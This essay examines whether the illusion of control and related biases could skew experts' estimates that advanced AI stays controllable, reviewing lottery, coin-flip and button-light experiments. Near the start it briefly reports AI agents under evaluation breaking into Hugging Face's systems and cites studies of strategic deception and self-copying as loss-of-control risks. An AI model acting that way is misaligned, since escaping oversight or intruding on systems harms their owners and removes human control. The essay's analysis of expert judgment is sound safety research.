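# Do biases about control distort expert judgments of whether advanced AI can be controlled?

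## What does it mean to say that a bias about control distorts expert judgment of AI?

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over an outcome. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with games of chance and simple laboratory tasks. Some people who work on AI safety suspect that it also affects judgments about whether humans can keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. If AI experts have this bias, they will tend to think advanced AI is easier to control than it is, and the governments and companies that rely on their advice may prepare too little.

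Expert judgment matters so much because nobody can test control over a system that does not exist yet, and tests on existing systems provide only limited evidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties, such as strategic deception and the ability of an AI to copy itself to other computers. They graded each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous properties, they suspect that no study ever will, because researchers could not responsibly run a realistic enough test. They also looked only at systems available up to mid-2025, and AI has advanced since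 then.

Real incidents provide some evidence about whether advanced AI can be controlled. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts under the United Nations, found that halting the agents was no assurance that humans can reliably control such systems, especially as they grow more capable. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

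Governments and companies have to decide anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their position the "evidence dilemma" because acting early may produce useless or harmful policies, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Warnings from inside the industry are already urgent. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported that the chief executive of Anthropic thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He claimed no precision for the number, which stood for several basic disagreements that he expects to remain unresolved until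 it is too late to change course. Estimates like his are judgments, so a bias in the people who make them would directly affect policy.

### What the experts are judging

Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct and shut down an AI system, including one more capable than they are. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. A controllability judgment is the probability or rating an expert gives for humans keeping control.

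Published definitions share this core but set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, so an agent that evades its operators for an afternoon might count. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". On a loose reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails already qualifies. Two experts could therefore put the risk at 5% and 60% only because they define the term differently.

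"Control" is no more settled. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, and that nobody had shown the problem to be solvable even in principle. He distinguished four kinds of control. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to clear Friday's calendar:

- Under explicit control the assistant obeys to the letter and deletes everything, including a hospital appointment.
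- Under implicit control it applies common sense and leaves the hospital appointment alone.
- Under what Yampolskiy calls aligned control it works out that the user wants a quiet day to write, and holds back phone calls as well.
- Under delegated control it clears the day without waiting for an order, because it believes the user would approve.

Giving the assistant more room to interpret orders reduces the damage from a badly worded one but makes the assistant harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues place loss of control in the middle of this range, at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

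That definition takes the developer's point of view, and it covers only one of the things an expert may have in mind. An engineer at an AI company who is asked about controlling AI might well think of the company's own model and staff.

A whole industry is less likely to keep control of its AI systems than any one developer is. Suppose that ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping control, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. People are bad at judging such combined probabilities. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, a 2025 literature review by Davies and Roy-Stang, describes an experiment in which participants could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90%. The first bet wins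 52% of the time and the second 48%, yet participants consistently chose the second. The review infers that if there are many ways to lose control of AI, each of them unlikely, people will probably underestimate the total risk. An expert could therefore be far too confident that the industry will keep control, even without overestimating how much influence anyone has.

Control can also mean humanity's control over the things it cares about. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers seldom establish what control is before they discuss losing it. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise by this definition, because it would happen anyway. On their account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated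 fake evidence overwhelms the courts. People might also keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling every AI system. An expert could, without contradiction, give a high estimate for a careful laboratory, a lower one for the industry and a still lower one for humanity. Answers to a survey question that doesn't specify which kind of control it means will therefore not be comparable.

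### The psychological terms

Psychologists use several related terms for people's beliefs and desires about control, and for the ways people's forecasts go wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | How much a person believes they, or a group they belong to, can influence an outcome | A gardener thinks that careful watering will decide the harvest |
| Illusion of control | Believing one has more influence over an outcome than one has | A lottery player thinks a ticket is likelier to win with numbers the player picked |
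| Locus of control | A person's general belief that outcomes depend on their own actions (internal) or on outside forces such as luck or powerful others (external) | After failing an exam, one student blames too little study and another blames the examiner |
| Desire for control | How much a person wants control, as distinct from how much they think they have | A nervous passenger would rather drive, knowing that the driver is better |
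| Optimism bias | Believing oneself less at risk than one's peers | A smoker expects to escape the diseases that other smokers get |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | It rains on seven in ten of the days for which a forecaster said 70% |

Only some of these are errors. Someone with an internal locus of control may be right about their own life, and wanting control is not a belief. Poor calibration is an error, but it is a general fault in handling uncertainty, and it can make a forecaster too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic. Davies and Roy-Stang give the example of people who are 98% sure that the ranges they name contain the true answer, when perhaps 68% of the ranges do.

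Ellen Langer, the psychologist who named the illusion of control in 1975, defined it as expecting "a personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tested language models for human biases, based a measurement on this definition. It described a business activity that succeeds half the time, told the model that it would be supervising the activity, and asked the model to estimate its own chance of success. Any answer above 50% counted as an illusion of control.

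Langer's wording is about success, though, and success is not the same as influence. The usual laboratory measure of actual influence is contingency:

contingency = P(outcome if one acts) − P(outcome if one does not act)

Suppose a lamp lights up 75% of the time whether or not a person presses a button, so the contingency between pressing and lighting is zero. A participant who reports having a good deal of influence over the lamp has an illusion of control. One who expects the lamp to light up 90% of the time is too optimistic, but may still know that the button does nothing.

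The same gap appears in expert opinion on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions two reasons experts give for finding catastrophic loss of control implausible: AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. An expert who holds the first view can put the chance of humans keeping control at 99% and think human effort has little to do with it. If that expert is wrong, the mistake is about what AI systems will be able to do. Only the second view rests on a belief about human influence, which is what an illusion of control would inflate. So a high controllability judgment is not in itself a sign of the bias. Researchers also can't repeat the business-activity test on such a judgment, because advanced AI has no known correct figure, like the 50% in that test, to compare it with.

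### Where the hypothesis comes from

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) introduced the idea of "prepotent" AI, which is roughly AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did and that humans collectively cannot stop once they have deployed it. In 2018, Andrew Critch drafted a passage for the report on biases that might keep developers from noticing that they had built such a system. A prospective coauthor, who ultimately did not join the paper, asked for the passage to be removed out of concern that academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science. Critch published it separately after a public statement in May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI had led more people to take the subject seriously.

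He argued that because no mature science exists for telling whether a system is prepotent, developers will fall back on intuition, and that intuitions about control are prone to a known error. Since prepotence is by definition a loss of human control, he called the illusion of control "extremely pertinent". He cited Langer's definition and a 1996 meta-analysis by Presson and Benassi of 53 experiments from 29 articles. He said he had picked biases whose experiments had held up when other psychologists repeated them, but he did not test for these biases in AI researchers.

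The argument shows that the bias and the problem both concern control, which is a good reason to look for an effect but only weak evidence that one exists. Guessing how much a button influences a lamp is quite different from guessing whether a machine could outmanoeuvre its makers, and people may not make the same mistake in both cases. Critch was also writing only about a team that misreads its own system at the moment of deployment, which leaves open whether the bias affects the answers that AI researchers in general give about future systems. He listed other biases that could produce the same complacency, including optimism bias and the habit of sticking with a failing project, so even a proven case of overconfidence would not show which bias caused it.

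Davies and Roy-Stang suspect something similar, but they base it on restraint bias, the tendency to overrate one's own self-control. In one experiment, smokers with inflated beliefs about their willpower exposed themselves to more temptation and smoked more. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that developers and policymakers might likewise overestimate their control in dealing with AI, and so be slow to notice some forms of losing it. They too offer this as a prediction for others to test.

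### What would have to be true

The hypothesis can be broken into five claims, and it fails if any of them is false. Researchers have examined most of these claims in other settings, but no known study has tested the hypothesis directly on AI experts.

1. People overestimate how much control they have. Langer's experiments suggested this, but the effect has to be more than a peculiarity of a few laboratory tasks.

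2. Experts do so too. Expertise might cure the error, since professionals often learn how their actions turn out. It might also feed it. Langer found that people become inappropriately confident when a situation has the marks of skill, and she named competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. Work at an AI company has all four. That is an inference from the job description, however, and nobody has measured it.

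3. The error carries over from "I" to "my laboratory" or "humanity". As Chin and colleagues note, the psychologist Ellen Skinner separated the agents of control from its means and its ends. Most experiments on the illusion of control have a single agent, the participant, whereas a controllability judgment is about thousands of people, most of them strangers to the expert. There is a possible bridge in what Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder called vicarious control in 1982, a sense of control that people get by identifying with powerful others. An engineer may well identify with an employer in this way. It is less obvious that an academic critic would identify with the AI industry.

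4. The error shifts controllability judgments. An expert may feel more in control than is warranted and still answer a survey from published arguments, or from what colleagues say. The surveys of AI experts show wide disagreement, but a spread of answers does not reveal what caused it.

5. Opposite errors do not cancel the shift. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that people who see a few AI safety failures may wrongly conclude that AI is inherently uncontrollable, and that a steady run of alarming headlines can make a danger seem larger than it is. Uncertainty itself can push the same way. People who are unsure of a quantity tend to give regressive estimates, pulled towards a middle value, so if the true chance of keeping control were very high, unsure experts would put it too low. A group of experts could include many who overrate their own influence and still be about right on average, or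 even too pessimistic.

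## How good is the evidence that people overestimate their control?

The first of the five claims, that people overestimate how much control they have, rests mainly on two kinds of experiment. In one, people either choose a lottery ticket or receive one at random, and researchers look for signs that the choosers think they are more likely to win. In the other, people press a button and judge how much influence they have over a light. Psychologists call both results an illusion of control, but only the button result has held up reasonably well. People often claim considerable influence over a light that comes on frequently, even when the button does nothing. The idea that choosing a ticket gives people a false sense of control has failed in large, careful tests.

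### Lottery tickets, cards and coins

The second of six experiments that Langer published in 1975 became the most famous. Some participants chose a lottery ticket and others got one from the experimenter, who later offered to buy the tickets back. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average asking price was $8.67 for a chosen ticket and $1.96 for an assigned one. Choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so Langer concluded that choice, which normally matters in games of skill, had made a game of chance feel like a game of skill.

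Her other experiments tested other features of skilled activity. *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) describes one in which 36 men bet up to 25 cents a round on drawing a higher card than an opponent who worked for Langer. The opponent was well dressed and confident with some of the men, but had a nervous twitch and a jacket that was too small with others. The men bet more against the awkward opponent, although awkwardness has no effect on which card a person draws. In another experiment, people were less willing to swap their tickets for ones with better odds if their own tickets carried letters of the alphabet rather than unfamiliar symbols.

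Langer inferred how much control these people thought they had from prices, bets and swaps, without asking them. But people can have other reasons for holding on to a ticket. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) suggests that the choosers may have liked their tickets more, since the tickets carried football players, letters or symbols. It also suggests that they may have dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then watching it win. Either motive would raise the price without any belief that the ticket was more likely to win.

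In the same year, Langer and Jane Roth asked people to call 30 coin flips. They faked the feedback so that everyone seemed to get 15 right, with the successes mostly early for some people, mostly late for others, and evenly spread for the rest. They then asked how many of another 100 flips each person would call correctly. The early winners said 54 on average, the even group 51 and the late winners 49. Langer and Roth took this as an illusion of control because the early winners gave higher estimates than the others. Presson notes that they did not report whether 54 was significantly above the 50 expected by chance. When Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno repeated the experiment in 1980, the early winners' estimates were not significantly above 50, and the late winners' were significantly below it. By Langer's own definition, which compares a person's expectations with the objective odds, the early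 winners had no clear illusion and the late winners were too pessimistic.

The difference between early and late winners seems real, though modest. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022) replicated it online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, but the difference was smaller than they had expected. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists this attempt and a second one by the same team in its entry on Langer and Roth's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*. It counts the first as a success and the second as mixed.

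### Buttons and lights

The second kind of experiment asks people directly how much influence they have. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested the theory that depressed people underestimate their ability to affect the world. *Sadder but Wiser? Maybe Not* (Barry, 2022), a *New York Times* article, describes their experiment. They sorted student volunteers into depressed and nondepressed groups by self-reported symptoms, gave each volunteer a button and a light that flashed now and then, and asked how much control the volunteer had over the light. To their surprise, the depressed students judged more accurately, while the nondepressed students tended to overestimate their control.

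Researchers can mark such answers right or wrong because they set the contingency themselves. Suppose a participant presses the button in 40 rounds and leaves it alone in another 40. Three arrangements of the light show how the calculation works:

| Arrangement | Light on after pressing | Light on without pressing | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent light, useless button | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
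| Rare light, useless button | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Button that partly works | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |

The button has no effect in either of the first two arrangements, but in the first the light usually comes on after a press. To discover that the button has no effect, a participant has to notice how often the light comes on without a press. Presson therefore told participants in his own version to press in some rounds and not in others.

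This is a better test than a ticket price because it measures belief about influence directly and has a true value to compare the answer with. However, chance can make the contingency a person sees differ from the one the table suggests. If a computer turns on the light at random 75% of the time, and a person presses in 20 rounds out of 40, luck will typically shift the contingency that person sees by about 0.14 in either direction. Someone who reports slight control may therefore be correctly describing what they saw. Presson allowed for this by comparing each answer with what the participant had seen. The correction matters because, in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often claimed influence over events they had not affected, but their claims followed chance coincidences between their actions and the events.

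### What the meta-analyses combined

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, seem to support the illusion of control. The earlier one, by Presson and Benassi (1996), is the one Critch relied on. It covered experiments on lotteries and card games, predictions of coin flips, attempts to influence dice by concentrating on them, and judgments about buttons and lights. A few researchers asked participants how much influence they had. Others inferred a belief in control from a refusal to trade a ticket or from a prediction of future success.

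Presson and Benassi found smaller effects when researchers asked about control directly. One possible explanation, from Langer, is that asking about control reminds people that they are playing a game of chance. A less favourable explanation is that part of the effect on prices and predictions had nothing to do with control. The larger effects are less useful for the hypothesis about AI experts, because the direct measures are the relevant ones.

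Stefan and David (2013), in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, covered later work and estimated the average effect at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which is moderate to large for psychology. With an effect of that size, the average person in a condition designed to create the illusion would score higher than about 73% of people in the comparison condition. But this estimate measures the effect of factors that researchers expected to induce the illusion, and a difference between groups does not show how far either group is from the truth. The coin-flip experiments, for example, found a clear difference between groups but little or no overestimation.

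Stefan and David warned that the experiments used such different measures that they may have captured different phenomena. Presson's dissertation supports the warning. He had 91 students press a button that had no effect on a light that came on often, predict a series of coin flips, and try to influence a series of dice throws by mental effort. Students who expected to do well on future coin flips also tended to think they had done well with the dice, with a correlation of 0.37. How much they overrated the button was almost unrelated to their answers about coins and dice, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.08. Single answers are noisy measures, which weakens correlations, but the answers about coins and dice were also single answers and still correlated. In a second study, with 182 students, judgments about contingency (how much an action affects an outcome) were again separate from judgments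 about performance.

So there may be no single trait that makes some people overrate their control across situations. An AI researcher who plays lucky numbers in the lottery would not necessarily misjudge the effect of a safety technique, and the average of 0.62 is not an estimate of how large the error in a controllability judgment would be.

### Does choosing create an illusion?

In 1995, long before the recent wave of replications, Anton Kühberger and colleagues reported four attempts to reproduce the effect found in the ticket experiment, all of which failed. They suspected that the few published successes might be exceptions among many unpublished failures. They allowed that this view might be too extreme, and that the effect might exist but only under conditions no one had yet identified.

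Klusowski and colleagues, who initially expected the effect to be robust, then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, people played small online lotteries in which some chose their numbers or colours and others received random ones. In the first experiment, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In later experiments, choosers did not bet more money on the result either, even when the researchers withheld the exact odds. In two further experiments, people chose or received one of several identical-looking chocolates, and the choosers did not expect to enjoy theirs more.

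An experiment may find no effect only because its measure is too crude. The tenth experiment tested for this by giving some people real control. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents on average. When the numbers had known chances ranging from 10% to 60%, choosers could pick a good one, and they bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for non-choosers. This suggests that bet size was sensitive enough to show an effect when choosing improved the odds.

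The researchers did find a difference when they asked people for probabilities. Participants saw identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar, and estimated the chance that the dollar was in theirs. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave an average estimate of 35.6%, and those who didn't choose gave 32.1%. The right answer was 33.3%. The difference is small, but it looks like the illusion Langer described.

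Klusowski and colleagues argue that choosers look overconfident because some people already have a favourite box, not because choosing changes what they believe. Suppose one participant in five believes the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, while everyone else correctly gives each box a third. When people choose, the believers all take the middle box and put their chances at 50%, which raises the group's average to 36.7%. When the experimenter assigns boxes at random, the believers get the middle box only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%.

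In their last two experiments, the researchers separated the explanations by asking people how likely each box was to win and comparing each person's highest rating. If choosing creates the illusion, that rating should rise once people have chosen, but it did not rise in either experiment. In the sixteenth experiment, it averaged 39.9% among people who had not yet picked a box, 38.4% among people who had chosen one, and 39.7% among people with an assigned box. In the two experiments, 33% and 26% of people gave unequal odds before choosing or receiving a box, although the researchers had told them that all the boxes had the same chance.

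Monson and colleagues repeated the seventeenth experiment with 3,064 people, about five times as many as in the original. They counted a person as holding an irrational belief if any of that person's estimates fell outside 33% to 34%. The share with irrational beliefs was 20.7% before anyone had a box, 22.2% after random assignment and 22.0% after choosing. They used a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, and found substantial evidence that choosing makes no difference. People with irrational beliefs tended to score higher on passive superstition, such as thinking that horoscopes are right too often for coincidence, and on a questionnaire about gambling problems.

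This is strong evidence that choice alone does not cause an illusion of control, at least where people know the odds or are playing a simple lottery. Klusowski and colleagues did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement, which Langer also proposed as causes, and picking a box once involves very little of any of them. Work at an AI company has all four of these marks of skill, and only choice has lost its support as a cause. The case for the other three still rests mostly on older and weaker experiments.

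The argument about earlier beliefs also applies to AI experts. If staff at AI companies were more confident about control than other researchers, their work might not be the reason. People who already thought AI was controllable may have been more willing to take the job. A survey at a single point in time couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Trusting someone else with a lottery

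What an AI expert is judging depends mostly on other people, so experiments in which people can let someone else gamble for them are closer to the expert's situation. Michael Wohl and Michael Enzle reported in 2009 that people have an "illusion of control by proxy", meaning that they try to gain control over chance by giving the task to someone they think is luckier. In three experiments, each participant met someone who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. Sometimes this person claimed to be very lucky, in one experiment by saying that they had won every gamble since touching a famous lucky coin. Participants could then play for themselves or ask the other person to play for them. Many asked the other person to play if that person had claimed to be lucky, but few did otherwise.

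Polak, Stasiuk and Chodzyńska (2023), in *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?*, suspected that people had other motives. Someone who hears a stranger boast of never losing might want to see the claim tested, or might think it rude to refuse the offer after such a long story. The researchers ran three experiments with 249 Polish students, using more believable characters. The students needed lottery numbers and could get them from a person they had read about or from a random number generator.

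The students showed no clear preference for people with good qualities. In the third experiment, 74 students split 36 to 38 between a highly competent person and the generator, and 35 to 39 between a lucky person and the generator. But they did avoid people with bad qualities. In the second experiment, only 8 of 34 took a number from a financial adviser who was both ignorant and untrustworthy, and only 11 of 34 took one from an unlucky lottery player. A bad adviser's lottery numbers are as good as anyone else's, so avoiding them was a mistake if the students thought they would lower their chances. The students may not have thought so, because, as Polak and colleagues point out, someone choosing between two equally good options may seize on any reason to reject one.

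These experiments do not refute the illusion of control by proxy. With 74 students, they could easily have missed a true preference of around 60% for the competent person. The students also couldn't pick their own numbers, as Wohl and Enzle's participants could. Still, the original finding now has a plausible alternative explanation, and an attempt to extend it has failed. This weakens the inference from "I am in control" to "my laboratory is in control". The students were indifferent between a competent stranger and a machine, which does not support the idea of vicarious control through powerful others. However, engineers have much closer ties to their colleagues, whose competence really does affect whether an AI system stays under control. Trusting them may be reasonable, and if the trust is excessive, lottery experiments are a poor way to estimate by how much.

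### Frequent success

The best-supported finding, from the button experiments, is that people rate their control over a light more highly when it comes on often, even if the button does nothing. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* summarises earlier work on this "outcome density effect", in which ratings are close to the correct value of zero when the light is rare, but people feel they have at least moderate control when it is frequent. The same paper notes that people usually detect even small changes in how much the button really affects the light, so they do respond to the evidence even though frequent success raises their ratings.

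Later experiments have confirmed the pattern. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, two experiments from 2020 varied how often a light bulb lit up, and people reported more control when it lit up more often. The difference in frequency explained about 14% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 49% in the second. The second figure is very large for psychology, but the gap suggests the size of the effect depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, both depressed and nondepressed participants overrated their control over an outcome they could not affect.

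That last result contradicts Alloy and Abramson's other finding, that depressed people do not overestimate their control. Their "sadder but wiser" hypothesis, also known as depressive realism, entered textbooks and popular culture. If it were right, people might be tempted to trust pessimistic AI experts over optimistic ones, though being pessimistic about AI is not the same as being depressed.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, retested the hypothesis that depressed people judge their control more accurately, using 246 online workers and 134 students. Neuroscience News describes the procedure in *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. Each person played 40 rounds with a button and a light bulb on a screen. In two of the three conditions the button did nothing, and the bulb lit up either a quarter or three quarters of the time.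 In the third, people had some control. People with more depressive symptoms were not more accurate in either sample. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control, while among the students symptoms made little difference.

Alloy told Barry that this was not a direct replication. She said the new team had repeated only the second of her four experiments, which had the weakest results, and had measured depression before the day of the experiment, so people's moods might have changed in between. The team had also asked people throughout the task how likely the bulb was to light up if they pressed the button, whereas she and Abramson had waited until the end. She also thought the results were hard to interpret because the nondepressed participants had shown no illusion of control.

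Her last objection matters for more than depression. If she is right, a careful experiment with the classic task failed to produce the illusion that the comparison depends on. One possible reason is that people who are repeatedly asked about the bulb's chances may notice that pressing makes no difference. In that case, the illusion depends partly on how researchers ask about it. Dev's experiment is a reason not to treat the illusion as a fixed feature of how people think, though it doesn't refute the other evidence on frequent success.

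The wider evidence on depressive realism is also weak. A 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found only a small overall effect, which varied with the methods used. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) found that psychiatric patients with major depression were less likely than others to overestimate control they did not have, but largely because they thought they had succeeded less often. When they did have control, they underestimated it. Depression lowered their estimates in both situations, which made them more accurate only when they had no control.

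People's prior expectations also affect their judgments. *Beyond mediation* (2025) tested this in an online experiment in which 150 psychology students judged whether a treatment worked. Their expectations changed how they behaved during the task, and so the evidence they saw, but also influenced their judgments directly. Experts have far stronger expectations about AI than students have about an invented treatment. Those expectations may rest on real knowledge, so their influence on a judgment is not always an error.

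The finding about frequent success is the most worrying for AI experts. Developers use safety measures on systems that behave acceptably most of the time, much as a participant presses a button and usually sees a light. Some of that good behaviour may come from the safety measures, and some from the systems not yet being capable of serious resistance. If developers credit all of it to their own efforts, they will expect too much of the same measures when the systems become more capable. Nobody has tested whether they do this. Unlike most participants in these experiments, developers can compare how a system behaves with and without a safeguard, but only once the system exists. The stakes also differ, and Dunn and Wilson found in 1990 that people were less prone to the illusion when more depended on a gamble, which suggests that small laboratory prizes may exaggerate it.

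The design of the button task also limits what it can show about people in general. When the button does nothing and the scale starts at zero, people can only be right or guess too high. In *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Collins describes an experiment in which Gino, Sharek and Moore gave people a button that worked 85% of the time. Those people underestimated their control.

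## Why do people misjudge control, and when do they underestimate it?

Psychologists devised most explanations of the illusion of control to account for people who overrate their influence. Those explanations don't easily explain why the participants underrated their control over a button that worked 85% of the time. Different explanations also lead to different predictions about AI experts. If people overrate control because their efforts usually seem to succeed, experts probably overrate their control over AI systems that usually behave as intended. If people give middling answers whenever they are unsure, experts could either overrate or underrate their control.

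### Protecting self-esteem

Clinical and social psychologists have usually explained the illusion of control as a defence of self-esteem. Helplessness is unpleasant, so people take credit for good outcomes and come to believe they can bring about more of them. If they are right, the illusion should be strongest when people badly want an outcome or see it as a reflection on themselves, and it should disappear when they have nothing at stake.

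Some of the evidence fits. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro, 2013) lists need for the outcome among the conditions that earlier experimenters had linked to the illusion. But *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* describes three cases in which people's self-esteem was supposedly not at risk. Some people asked somebody else to roll dice for them, some sports spectators believed they had influenced their team's results, and some people credited a fake medicine after only hearing that someone had taken it and felt better.

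The first two cases don't rule out a wish to feel good about oneself as the cause, since a fan's pride may well depend on the team and someone who hands over the dice still wants to win. The medicine case is stronger evidence against that explanation, because the participants had no part in the treatment and nothing obvious to gain from believing in it. The wish therefore can't be the only cause of such errors, though it may add to them. If it does, engineers who build AI safeguards should overrate them more than equally knowledgeable outsiders do. No known study has compared the two groups.

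### Intention and connection

In 1998, Suzanne Thompson and colleagues proposed that people judge their control with a rule of thumb, the control heuristic, which would explain their misjudgments without any such motive. According to the abstract of *Illusions of Control*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, the heuristic depends on whether a person intended the outcome and whether the person's action seems connected to it.

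The button that closes a lift's doors shows how the rule can go wrong. A passenger wants the doors to close, presses the button, and sees them close a moment later. Both ingredients are present, so the passenger feels in control. Yet most building managers have deactivated the button, according to LearnMoore's *Illusions of Control*, a post on the psychologist Don Moore's website. The doors would have closed anyway, but the rule of thumb leaves out what happens when one does not act, which is half of the contingency calculation.

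The rule often works well, since people do cause many of the things they intend and then see happen. It should mislead them most when they know beforehand which outcome they want and pay attention mainly to successes. *Illusions of Control* lists both among the settings where the illusion is particularly likely, along with familiarity and personal involvement.

The same rule should also make people underestimate their control in some situations, because an action can have effects that nobody intended, or effects so delayed that nobody connects them with it. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and then sees it refuse, intended the result and can see its connection to the training. By this rule, the developer would be too confident in the training. The developer might also give too little credit to a safeguard against a rare failure, because nothing happens when it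 works. These predictions about AI are inferences from the heuristic, which Thompson and colleagues did not develop with AI in mind.

### Frequent success and frequent action

Researchers who study how people learn associations treat the illusion of control as one case of the illusion of causality, in which people see a causal link between two things that coincide by chance. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* names two conditions that strengthen the illusion: frequent success (high outcome density) and frequent use of the supposed cause. Frequent use has a particularly strong effect when success is also frequent.

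A useless herbal remedy shows why both might matter. Each row of this table describes 100 patients, who recover equally often with and without the herb:

| Patients who take the herb | Recovery rate | Take it and recover | Take it, don't recover | Don't take it, recover | Don't take it, don't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
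| 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

The contingency is zero in every row, but the number of patients who take the herb and recover ranges from 4 to 64. These coincidences seem to impress people more than the other three kinds of case do. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* reports that participants make stronger causal judgments when experimenters increase the number of coincidences, whether or not the cause has any effect. In the first row, a doctor would see 64 apparent successes and only 20 patients who went without the herb, too few for the comparison to stand out.

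The illusion can also affect what people do afterwards. In the first experiment of *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, 70 adults tried to light a bulb with two buttons that had no effect on it. The bulb lit up in 70% of rounds for one group, 50% for another and 30% for a third. Everyone then played for money with the bulb set to 50% and the payment shrinking from ten cents to one, and could stop at any time. The 70% group played 169 of these rounds on average, the 50% group 159 and the 30% group 148. People played about 12 rounds longer for every extra ten points of control they had reported on a 100-point scale.

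A second experiment put 99 men into a rigged contest after a similar training phase. The men who had seen frequent success expected to have more control than their opponent, and they stayed in the losing contest about 18 rounds longer. But in this experiment, their ratings of control did not explain the extra persistence. Early success may have encouraged them in some other way, for example by putting them in a good mood.

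The order of successes also matters, although researchers disagree about how. Ejova and colleagues had 334 people bet on free kicks in a computer game modelled on a slot machine. Everyone won 8 of 48 rounds, but the wins came mostly early, mostly late, evenly, or at both ends. People credited their own skill most when the rate of success rose over time. Four earlier studies had found more perceived control after early wins, and one after late wins. Ejova and colleagues point out that one of the four, Langer and Roth's coin-flip experiment, did not ask about control directly. A run of late wins may feel like learning. Misremembering the number of wins can't explain the result, because late wins did not change how many wins people remembered.

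AI developers also see frequent success, and they act frequently, because companies rarely release a system without safeguards. Like the doctor in the first row of the table, they see many cases of safeguards together with good behaviour and few of either one alone. The frequent-success account implies that a long run of well-behaved systems would inflate their confidence, and that a steadily improving record might inflate it further. This is an inference, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face should lower the confidence of anyone who judges by frequency.

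### A reasonable guess from ordinary experience

People may develop an illusion of control without overweighting any evidence. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* used simulations to show that sensitivity to chance coincidences between actions and events was enough to produce false claims of control, without any further bias. Adam Harris and Magda Osman had gone further in 2012, arguing that people's everyday experience can make it rational to infer control in a situation that happens to offer none.

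The argument is Bayesian, meaning that it treats a judgment as a combination of earlier experience and new evidence. Suppose that 80% of the situations a person has met that involved choice, practice and an opponent also rewarded skill. The person now plays an unfamiliar game with all three features and wins often. Suppose that a run this good has a 60% chance of happening if skill matters and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The probability that skill matters is then

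(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.54, or about 89%.

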